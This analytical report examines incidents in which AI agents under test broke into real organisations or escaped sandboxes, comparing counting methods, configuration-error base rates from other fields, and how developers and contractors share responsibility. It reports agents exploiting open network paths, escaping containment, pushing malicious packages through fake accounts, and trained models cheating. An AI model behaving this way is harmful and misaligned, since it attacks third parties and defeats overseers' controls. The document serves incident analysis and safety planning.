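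These percentages do not predict how often real incidents will happen, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the task was designed to be impossible. Every model that did serious harm also said, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates, although Anthropic cautions against relying on the exact order.

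Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it did find that it had left some training exercises out of the final version of Mythos 5, including tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed. It had suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

The September revision changed the answer to question 5 but not to question 4, since Anthropic still calls the configuration error the "proximate cause". The revised diagnosis deserves more weight than the July one because it rests on experiments and is less flattering to the company. Both diagnoses come from the developer, but in September Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate the incidents independently.

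### What counts as one case

The table below covers public cases in which an agent under test broke into a real organisation's systems or tried to deceive people outside the test. It omits the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, because no account describes a break-in.

| Case | Kind of failure | Incidents | Organisations broken into | Would the intended setting have prevented it? | Would a better-behaved agent have stopped? |
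|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Open path | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Open path | 1 | 1 | Yes | Probably |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Open path | 1 | 1 | Yes | Unclear |
| Gemini at Irregular | Open path | 1 | 3 | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Escape | 1 | At least 2 | No | Yes |
| AISI's cyber range | Out-of-scope action | 1 | None known | In some runs at most | Yes |

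By incident, seven of the nine cases (78%) are open-path failures, but the share depends on what counts as an incident. If each company that Gemini broke into is a separate incident, the share is 9 of 11 (82%). OpenAI also describes an episode on 26 May in which agents in an unrelated project used a permitted web service, and credentials they had found exposed, to create a repository on Hugging Face. Adding that episode to the original nine as an out-of-scope action gives 7 of 10 (70%).

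The number of organisations attacked is uncertain because some cases may share a victim. The open-path cases involve nine organisations if every victim was different, but only six if OpenAI's model, Meta's model and Gemini, in one of its three break-ins, all attacked the same company as Opus 4.7. The other cases involve two organisations, Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud platform Modal whose application OpenAI's agents took over. Open-path cases therefore account for between 6 of 8 organisations (75%) and 9 of 11 (82%).

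Defining harm more broadly changes the share considerably. The Decoder reports that credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face were compromised in the OpenAI incident. Counting all five platforms as victims lowers the share to between 55% and 64%. In the Mythos 5 incident, 15 outside systems ran the malicious package, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors. If they belonged to 15 different vendors, the share would rise above 90% if we counted each vendor as harmed and only the two victims on OpenAI's side.

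Counting underlying faults gives a much lower figure. If the cases at Irregular all stem from one misunderstanding about internet access, there is one open-path fault, one escape and one out-of-scope failure, so open-path faults make up a third of the total. Anthropic's descriptions suggest up to three technical routes: Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection, Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found in the exercise, and the other two models shared an outbound path. Counting these three routes separately would raise the share to three-fifths.

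Counting by runs produces the most lopsided comparison. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unsanctioned activity at OpenAI, though many of them may have only read or posted messages. The open-path cases account for at least 12 runs: seven with Anthropic's models, three with Gemini, and at least one each for OpenAI and Meta.

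| What is counted | Open-path failures | Escapes | Out-of-scope actions | Open-path share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| Organisations broken into | 6 to 9 | 2 | 0 | 75% to 82% |
| Underlying faults | 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 33% to 60% |
| Runs or agents involved | At least 12 | About 1,200 | 10 | About 1% |

The right unit to count depends on the purpose. An insurer would want the number of organisations harmed. Someone deciding which checks to require should count underlying faults, because fixing a fault prevents all the incidents it would have caused. By that measure there have been only three to five independent failures, too few to support any percentage.

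All seven open-path incidents also come from the environments of one contractor, Irregular. Without Irregular's cases, the table would have only two. This does not show that Irregular was more careless than its competitors, because it served all four developers, and once one of them had found a problem, the others had a reason to check Irregular's environments too.

### Why 6 in 141,006 and 10 in 122 are different quantities

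Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found break-ins in six of them, or about 0.004%. AISI found unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Taken at face value, AISI's rate is more than 1,900 times as high.

The two denominators measure exposure differently. The chance of an incident in a run is the chance that the run has an open path, multiplied by the chance that the agent misuses an open path when it has one. At AISI every run had internet access, so the first number was 1 and the 8.2% estimates the second. Anthropic has not said in how many of the 141,006 runs the connection was open. The chance of misuse was 1 in 23,501 if it was open in all of them, but 1 in 235 if it was open in only 1%, or about 1,410 runs. The 1% is hypothetical, but without the real share, the published figure cannot be used to estimate how often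 agents misuse an open connection.

The numerators also differ. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any distinct action beyond the scope of the test, including failed attempts. AISI's count might be close to zero if it used Anthropic's standard. Anthropic's count could be higher under AISI's standard because it would include failed break-in attempts.

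The tests also differed. AISI ran one difficult challenge, sometimes with a faulty prompt, while Anthropic's total covers many evaluations, presumably including some in which the agent found the flag quickly and had no reason to look elsewhere. The overall rate also depends on which models were tested. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of 44. Zero in 44 is weak reassurance, because a true rate of about 7% would still produce that result one time in twenty.

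Even these figures depend on the runs being independent, and they were not. At AISI, later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left. Four of Anthropic's six runs were repeats of the same evaluation against the same company.

Adding the fourth Anthropic incident to the July rate would give 7 in 141,006, but the 141,006 runs do not include the one in which it occurred. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Dividing that total by seven gives one case in 69 million transcripts, but this rate mostly reflects how many irrelevant transcripts the search included.

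The figures for Mythos 5 vary widely with the test conditions and the behavior being counted. It took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs when the task was impossible and an auditor was provoking it, and unsanctioned actions in 21% of AISI's runs. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July, only one Mythos 5 run led to a break-in, though Anthropic has not said how many runs that model had. An evaluator therefore cannot give a client a meaningful "escape rate" for a model without describing the test.

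### Cases that nobody has published

The table includes only cases that someone noticed, classed as incidents and chose to disclose. Anthropic began its review only in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and other evaluators may have similar cases in old transcripts. METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. AISI said it was auditing its past tests. Reviews that find no incidents are also useful evidence, but a count of published incidents omits them.

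Misconfigurations that cause no harm are even less likely to become public. In August Anthropic reported on a scan of recent internal tests of its unreleased models. In the tests that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", none of which led to the compromise of an outside system. Anthropic did not describe them or say how many there were. Setup faults therefore occur in a large developer's own environments too, and the scan suggests that they were more common there than escapes, by an unknown margin.

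Developers also have an interest in attributing a case to the setup, because a wrong setting in a contractor's environment is easier to explain to customers than a model that reasons its way past warnings. Anthropic revised its first diagnosis within six weeks, but secondary records may still give the old one. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. Software generated its summary, and the entry dates from before the September assessment. A count of causes based on such entries would mostly reflect developers' first statements.

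The best-known list of agent misbehaviour, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has the opposite bias. It contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It would exclude a case in which an agent innocently used a connection that had been left open, so it cannot show what share of failures come from setup. The list is also not a random sample of misbehaviour. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing those it found most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes.

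The list is better evidence of what agents do once they misbehave. METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 cases, and in five the agent took active steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

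METR has also proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Most of this concerns question 5. Such an investigation could explain an agent's motives thoroughly without establishing who had specified the network or whether anyone had tested it, so an assessor would need to add those questions.

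### Whether the open-path share will fall

Open-path failures should become rarer if developers and contractors check their environments properly, because the faults at Irregular were simple. Escapes may become more common as agents get better at finding unknown flaws. Both changes would lower the share of open-path failures.

More capable agents could also cause incidents by finding old configuration errors that weaker models never noticed. A wrong setting does no harm until something finds it, and OpenAI warns that a group of agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured environment. Greater capability also makes it harder to separate setup failures from agent failures. A package mirror with an unpatched flaw stops a weak agent, but to a strong one it may be little different from an open connection.

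Better behaviour would reduce every kind of failure, and there is some evidence of improvement. In a simulation where the agent could finish ordinary software work only by probing or breaking its sandbox, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Results were less encouraging in the capture-the-flag simulation, where the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, at 21% and 22%. Mythos 5 did unusually badly, so a comparison that starts from it makes progress look steadier than it has been.

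Anthropic also tested its models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, making the exploits easy so that the test measured willingness. None of its production models attacked, but a model it had trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. Willingness to escape seems to depend a good deal on training, and a developer that checks its training tasks poorly could produce a model much worse than its predecessors.

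XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation. If they noticed, the good results might not carry over to a test accidentally connected to the real internet. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the situation was fake, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. But this evidence comes from what the models wrote in their reasoning, and Anthropic's July diagnosis went wrong by taking such statements at face value.

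The open-path share is a poor measure of progress because it could fall if networks are better sealed or if more agents are breaking through barriers. Reporting separate counts of open paths found, open paths used and barriers defeated, each with the number of runs it is based on, would distinguish the two cases.

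## How often configuration and human error cause failures in other fields

The public record of containment failures contains only three to five independent faults, too few to estimate how often settings are wrong. Researchers have counted the causes of computer failures since the 1980s, but the share they attribute to human error ranges from 4% to more than half. The range is wide largely because the studies chose and classified their cases differently, so an assessor needs to know how a figure was produced before applying it to a sandbox.

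### Internet and cloud outages

Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003), in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied 138 failures that affected users of a web portal, a content-hosting service and a service whose users mostly read data. They used the operators' records, which covered between three months and a year at each service. They counted the staff as a component of the system, like the hardware and software, and attributed each failure to the first component that went wrong.

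By that rule, operator error was the largest single cause of failure at the portal (33%) and the hosting service (36%). At all three services, more than half of the operator errors that led to a failure were configuration errors. So configuration errors caused at least about a sixth, and possibly a third, of the failures at the portal and the hosting service.

Most of these errors happened during normal maintenance, when operators were adding hardware or installing software. The third service had simpler software and fewer day-to-day changes, and its failures came mainly from network problems. An evaluator who builds or alters an environment for each new model, sometimes with results due in two or three days, works in conditions that make configuration errors likely.

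Hardware and software failed more often than operators made mistakes, but the services had spare components that took over, so users seldom noticed. Spares gave much less protection against operator error, because operators tended to change files that affected the whole service or a large part of it. Sandboxes built from a single template have the same weakness, because a wrong network rule in the template reaches every copy.

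The study has two limits that matter for containment. It covers only failures that users could notice, and it leaves out security incidents, which the three services had recorded inconsistently. For the failures it did cover, operators had often entered a cause in the database that contradicted their own written account of the problem, so the researchers used the written accounts instead.

A later study, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016), found much less human error. The researchers collected news reports and public post-mortems on 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular services between 2009 and 2015, and gave each outage one or more cause tags. Configuration accounted for 10% of the tags that named a cause, and human error for 4%.

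The 10% is a share of tags, though the paper presents it as a share of outages. One outage can have several tags. Of the 242 outages with a known cause, 34 (14%) had a configuration tag. The other 355 had no reported cause, so the share across all 597 outages could be anywhere from 6%, if none of those involved configuration, to 65%, if all of them did.

The tagging rules also kept the human share low. When a report blamed a configuration problem without giving details, the researchers used only the configuration tag, because software can corrupt settings too. Failed upgrades had their own tag, the most common at 16%, whereas Oppenheimer and colleagues counted an operator's mistake during an upgrade as operator error. Gunawi and colleagues find the 4% encouraging compared with the much higher rates reported 15 years earlier. Some of the improvement may be real, but the methods differ too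 much to measure it.

The table compares both results with older ones that Oppenheimer and colleagues collected.

| System | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem fault-tolerant computers, 1986 | Operator error | 42% of failures |
| Tandem computers, 1989 | System operations | 15% of outages |
| VAX computers, 1993 | System management | Just over 50% of crashes |
| US telephone network, study from 1997 | Human error | More than 50% of incidents, about 30% of customer minutes lost |
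| Internet portal and hosting service, 2003 | Operator error | 33% and 36% of failures |
| 32 cloud services, 2009 to 2015 | Human error | 4% of known-cause tags |

Jim Gray produced both Tandem figures, only three years apart. He attributed each failure to the last component in the chain, so a wrong setting that later crashed a program would count as a software failure. In the telephone data, human error caused more than half of the incidents but less than a third of the lost service, so those incidents were on average shorter or affected fewer people than the others.

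### Percentages from support desks

In two sources that draw on customer support records, misconfiguration accounts for about a quarter of cases. Zhou (2011), in a research summary on storage company NetApp's website, attributes 25% of support cases at an enterprise supplier to misconfiguration and only 5% to software bugs. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) gives 27% for a major US storage company. The two figures may well come from the same company's records, in which case they do not confirm each other.

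Both figures count requests for help. Customers contact a supplier when they cannot get a product to work, so the records will include many setup problems that harmed nobody, few mistakes that customers corrected themselves, and almost none that they never noticed. Neither figure can show that misconfiguration causes a quarter of all failures or of all security breaches.

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 misconfigurations, 309 from a commercial storage system and the rest from four open-source systems. Because the sample included only misconfigurations, it cannot be used to estimate what share of failures they cause. Studies of this kind are more useful for finding out which mistakes a check would catch.

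Depending on the system, between 70% and 86% of the cases were mistakes in setting a parameter. Only 38% to 54% of those mistakes clearly broke a rule about format or permitted values, the kind of error an automatic checker can find. In the rest, roughly half, the software accepted the value, but it did not do what the user needed. Leaving internet access on in a sandbox is a mistake of this kind. Docker accepts the setting because many users want it, so a checker could catch the mistake only if someone had specified that this environment should be sealed.

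Between 22% and 57% of the cases also involved settings outside the failing system, some of them on other machines. An assessor who reads only a sandbox's own configuration file could therefore miss a fault in the firewall, the name-lookup server or the package mirror.

### Defects in AI infrastructure

AI developers have published some evidence from their own infrastructure, mostly about training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in an environment that scores its attempts. Staff build these environments, like test sandboxes, in large numbers and under time pressure. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for defects. It fixed the flagged environments before using them again.

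The defects included tasks on which a model could cheat, broken tasks, and misconfiguration. Anthropic has not said how many fell into each group, but the share with a wrong setting was presumably below the total. However, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and the review missed other flawed environments. Anthropic says that by the spring its staff were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

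Anthropic tries not to train models on their written reasoning, because they might learn to hide what they are really thinking. It accidentally did so in a fraction of training runs, and traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments. Nothing had visibly broken, so a study of outages would not have counted these misconfigurations.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes failures of a different sort, on the platform that runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek's sandboxes for training and testing. Agents caused some failures while searching for leaked answers, but others came from ordinary commands and simple mistakes. One agent searched every file on a machine for a piece of text, accidentally read a special system file, and triggered a bug that crashed the operating-system kernel. In a hacking exercise, another agent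 ran attack commands in its own container instead of on a separate target machine, and crashed the kernel it was running on. A third started a command that prints endless output, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of it.

An agent with a command line does much of the work of a human operator and can make the same mistakes, but the older studies counted only mistakes made by people. If a containment record's only categories were "human error" and "agent escape", the agent that attacked its own container would fit neither.

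Huang and colleagues do not report how often such failures happen, but even a low rate could mean frequent failures on their platform. One unit of about 160 machines runs about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, so a failure that affected one sandbox in a million would happen about three times a day.

The most direct statement about sandboxes is a judgement that is not based on a count of failures. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly working against its developer, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) replied that a model might need neither if an employee mistakenly gave it too much access.

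In one of their scenarios, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that has a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects credentials, sends them outside and sets itself up on an external system. The reviewers rated this as moderately plausible without further defences, and wrote that human error "should be expected as a baseline assumption". By the date of their paper, April 2026, at least one of Irregular's tests had already run with an unintended internet connection that nobody had noticed.

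A single faulty change can do a lot of damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. A table that counts incidents by cause would list each of these as one case, so a small share of incidents can still account for a large share of the harm.

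### "Human error" as an explanation

Irregular blamed "human oversight" for giving its fictional company a real company's name. Microsoft argues in *Common traps to avoid*, a training unit on reviewing incidents, that explanations like this end an investigation just as it is about to become useful. Microsoft considers human error a symptom and says investigators should ask why the action made sense to the person at the time.

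Investigators had blamed a series of B-17 bomber accidents on pilot error. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that C-47 transport planes never had such accidents, though thousands of them were flying in the same region. In the B-17 cockpit, the switches for the landing gear and the wing flaps were about three inches apart and worked the same way, so a pilot who meant to retract the flaps after landing could easily retract the wheels instead. Chapanis glued a small rubber wheel to one switch and a flap-shaped piece to the other, and the accidents stopped.

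The comparison with the C-47 is the main evidence for this argument. If carelessness had been the main cause, C-47 pilots should have had similar accidents. An investigator of sandbox faults could similarly check whether users of one tool leave the network open more often than users of another.

Inspect's configuration file can open the network without the user meaning it to, which makes it a trap much like the B-17's switches. Retraining one user who falls into it would leave it in place for the next. A tool that kept the network closed until the user explicitly asked to open it would protect every user.

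A mishap at one of the services Oppenheimer and colleagues studied shows how little the label "human error" can explain. The service's tape backup had not worked for a year and a half because of a configuration problem. Staff had given the repair low priority because a second machine held a copy of the data. One night the main disk failed, and later that night an operator who did not know this wiped the second machine.

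The researchers classed both the wiping and the neglected backup as operator errors, though "arguably understandable ones". Telling the operator to be more careful would not have helped much, because wiping the machine was reasonable given what they knew. A prominent alarm about the failed disk, or a working tape backup, would probably have saved the data. The equivalent in a test environment is a known fault in one layer of containment that staff tolerate because another layer still works.

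Automation can prevent some mistakes, but it can also spread them. Gunawi and colleagues describe a faulty upgrade script that reinstalled machines holding live data. In another outage, an operator turned on a setting for one type of storage, but the pre-release tests had covered only another type. An automatic check would have helped there only if it had compared the change with what the team had tested.

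Microsoft goes further and warns investigators against statements about what people failed to do, such as that an engineer did not check a configuration. Applied strictly, this advice would rule out asking whether a correct setting would have prevented the harm. Assessors need to ask that question, because requirements are meant to prevent the next incident. But the answer only identifies the setting, and someone still has to find out why the wrong value looked right to the person who chose it and why nobody noticed the mistake afterwards.

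### Which findings apply to agent containment

An assessor should not use any of the outage percentages as the probability that a sandbox is misconfigured. Outage studies begin with a service that has stopped working, and a sandbox with an unintended internet connection keeps working. It may even seem to work better, because downloads succeed. Nobody complains, so the fault can last about six months, as Irregular's did. Counts based on complaints and visible failures will understate such faults by an unknown amount.

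Oppenheimer and colleagues reviewed 40 failures at the portal and asked which techniques could have prevented them or reduced their effects. Testing the live service would have helped most often, in 26 cases, compared with nine for extra redundancy. These are judgements made in hindsight. Live testing had an advantage because separate test clusters tended to differ slightly from the real ones despite everyone's best intentions, so a test on a copy could pass while the real system was faulty. A check on a copy of a sandbox has the same weakness.

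Anthropic's figure of over 10% is closer to what an assessor needs, because it measures the share of environments that have defects, whether or not anyone noticed a failure. The figure comes from one company's training environments, though, and includes many defects unrelated to network access. It is a reason to expect defects to be common in environments that people build quickly and in large numbers, but it does not estimate how many sandboxes have an open network path.

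Agents also make existing faults more dangerous. Oppenheimer and colleagues note that a flaw can have no effect until somebody first uses the faulty component in a particular way. People mostly use a website in the same few ways, whereas an agent stuck on a task may try hundreds. On DeepSeek's platform, agents looking for answers searched internal logs, scanned the network for reachable services and used software download services to fetch existing solutions. After DeepSeek restricted access to some files, one agent tried to get round the restriction with an obscure file operation. The attempt damaged the file system so badly that it shut down.

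Repeated runs also make an incident more likely. Suppose an environment has an open path, and an agent finds and misuses it in 1% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 10% over ten runs and more than 99% over 500. In a long series of tests, the chance of an incident therefore approaches the chance that the environment was faulty at the start. The number of runs this takes depends on how often the agent misuses the path. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, the chance of an incident over 500 runs is only about 5%.

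None of these studies measured the most useful base rate, which would be the share of supposedly sealed environments that have an open path. Evaluators could provide it by publishing how many environments they checked and how many they found open. Until they do, the safest basis for planning is the reviewers' baseline assumption that some setting will be wrong and a test should stay contained when it is.

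## Dividing responsibility between the AI developer and the contractor

Planning for a wrong setting only helps if somebody is responsible for finding it. When a developer and a contractor share a test, each can reasonably assume that the other has checked the settings. If each firm's check would catch 90% of faults, two independent checks would together miss about 1%. But if each firm skips its check because it is counting on the other's, they will miss every fault without either noticing anything wrong.

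Contractors bring risks besides faulty setup. A developer may apply weaker controls to its contractors' traffic than to its customers'. A contractor's own staff, or someone who steals its access to the models, may misuse that access. When several developers use the same supplier, a single fault can affect all of them.

### Who could have found the open connection

In Irregular's tests, Anthropic wrote the prompt that told Claude it had no internet access, and Irregular built the network that gave Claude that access.

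| Part of the test | Who provided it | Who else could have checked it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that there was no internet access | Anthropic | Irregular, if it saw the prompt | It was false in all four incidents |
| Network | Irregular | Anthropic, by testing it from inside | It was open to the internet |
| Fictional company's name | Irregular | Anthropic | It matched a real domain in one scenario |
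| Limits on where the agent could look | Neither | Either | All four prompts lacked them |
| Live monitoring | Unclear | Either | Nobody stopped the runs in time |
| Review of transcripts | Anthropic, mostly on a sample; Irregular's practice is unclear | Either | Neither noticed the break-ins until late July |

Anthropic accepts that both firms could have tested the routes to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the runs, or read the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Any one of these checks might have exposed the fault.

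Neither company has explained exactly what the misunderstanding was, and the remedy depends on it. If both firms believed the environment was sealed, either could have found the fault by trying to reach an outside address from inside it. But if Irregular's engineers meant the environment to be connected, Irregular could have checked the network against its own design and found nothing wrong. Only a comparison with what Anthropic expected would have revealed the problem.

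The agent's instructions may have had a similar gap. Irregular says they included the target's addresses, which gave the agent a starting point but did not define where it must stop. Each firm may have thought the other's text covered those limits.

Irregular's environment had been open since at least January when Anthropic began a company-wide effort in early April to improve its own security. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all", Anthropic wrote in August. The company had considered a test range full of fictional targets low-risk because it held nothing worth stealing. That reasoning covers the risk to the developer's secrets but not what an agent might do to outsiders.

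It is still not public who, if anyone, was responsible for monitoring the network. US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone at either firm had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and whose job it was to review them. Casar (2026) complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic's reply had not addressed this. If nobody had been given the job, the first failure was organisational rather than technical.

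Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is not an admission of legal fault, but it is a sensible default. The developer decides whether to supply a model with reduced safeguards, so it can refuse until it has seen evidence that the environment is sealed. A contractor can promise that the environment is sealed, but it has less reason to delay a paying customer's test.

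### Contractor traffic without filters

Anthropic's human-feedback work shows how a safeguard can fail on the developer's side rather than the contractor's. People employed by outside vendors talk to a model or rate its answers, and the developer uses the results to improve it. Anthropic normally runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but it disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that they did not run on any of the traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges.

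The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant for internal use only. It switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never received the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic's systems in effect treated vendors' workers as staff, though Anthropic had not vetted them. The vendors did the vetting, and many had no screening that could have stopped the kind of attacker the filters were for. Anthropic wrote that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

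In an earlier account of its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it manually vetted people who use its models without these filters, looking at whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they followed its policies and how well they protected information. The contractors got similar access without that vetting because nobody had recognised them as exempt users. In its February risk report, Anthropic had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk.

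Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors assigned to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random transcripts from the contractors' assigned attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

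This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but less so about the control. Anthropic argued that the risk was low partly because most conversations were short. But contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so a determined one could have spread a project over many short conversations, which a search of one transcript at a time might miss. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely, and raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

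An assessor who inspected only the vendors would have found weak screening but missed the absent filters, because no vendor had misconfigured anything. A developer needs its own list of every group that uses its models and the safeguards meant to apply to each, and someone should test those safeguards from the contractor's side. Sending a harmless test request that the classifiers should block would have revealed the fault at any time in those eleven months.

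### Stolen and misused access

External evaluators are attractive targets for attackers because they may have access to models that the public cannot use. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems and believes that neither exposed sensitive information.

In March a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a web page that was supposed to require a login. A flaw in the page's AI-written code silently turned the login off. An attacker found the page and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets a program use a developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

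METR was slow to notice the theft partly because heavy traffic and strange errors are normal for an evaluator. The developer had also donated the credits, so METR received no bill that might have revealed the theft, and such keys could not be given a spending limit at the time. The developer evidently did not warn METR, since METR traced the theft and then told the developer. As before, the two organisations had left a responsibility unassigned, in this case monitoring the account.

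The stolen key worked only for public models because METR had kept this researcher away from anything more sensitive. That separation limited the damage more than any attempt at detection did.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but it included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained private data.

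Between March and June, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR has not reported any threat to the credentials for this access, but a thief who obtained them might have reached unreleased models from several developers through one small non-profit.

A contractor's own workers can also misuse access. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, without its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. The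 security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the access went through the vendor environment, not Anthropic's main commercial service.

Anthropic's quick response to the tip is less impressive because the route had already been open for several weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same disclosures, thezvi considered biological misuse unlikely and worried most about distillation, in which someone trains another model on the stolen outputs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also mentions unauthorised users reaching a restricted Mythos model. This may be the same case, so an assessor should not count it as a second one without more information.

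All of this can happen without an agent escaping, because a thief with the key to a model with reduced safeguards can run the model outside the sandbox. Keeping keys out of the agent's environment, as Anthropic now asks partners to do, stops the agent from finding them but does not protect the evaluator's other servers or its staff's laptops. An assessor therefore has to examine how the evaluator stores and limits its keys as well as how it isolates its tests.

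### Several developers, one supplier

Irregular told the affected developers about its faulty environment in late July, but the cases became public at different times. The first and last disclosures were seven weeks apart (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular declined to give details when a reporter asked on 7 August whether any other client was affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had come forward by then, and Google's cases became public six weeks later.

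Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and a contractor that talked freely about its clients' unreleased models would soon lose those clients. But the arrangement left outsiders unable to tell how far the fault extended, even though Irregular knew of another affected client. If Irregular had been less willing to pass on the warning, the arrangement could also have kept one developer from learning of a fault that another had found.

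Sharing a contractor also has advantages. Anthropic's discovery led to warnings for Irregular's other customers within days, and Irregular could repair the environment once for everyone. Four separate contractors with the same fault might each have had to find it alone.

Using more evaluators would reduce the damage from one bad template, but it would give more organisations access to unreleased models. A small new evaluator may also have weaker security than METR or Irregular. Adding evaluators would help less if they all used the same sandboxing tools with the same defaults. In the short term, requiring evaluators to warn every customer about a shared fault would probably help more than adding evaluators. The warning need not identify the developer whose test revealed the fault.

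### What the agreement should settle

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. These include sealing the environment by default, verifying the configuration before every evaluation, stating the scope in the prompt, and ending runs that go outside it. The published list does not give Anthropic a right to inspect the environment, and it does not cover liability or notification deadlines. Anthropic's contracts may do so, but neither Anthropic's nor Irregular's account of the incidents describes the contract between them.

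The agreement should start with a scope statement that both firms sign and that states plainly whether the internet is reachable. Irregular has promised a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. The document will be more useful if the firms derive the prompt, the firewall rules and the monitor's instructions from it. Raftari proposes "executable scope contracts" for this purpose, meaning limits that software enforces. If Anthropic's prompt and Irregular's network had both come from one such document, a mismatch over internet access would have been very unlikely.

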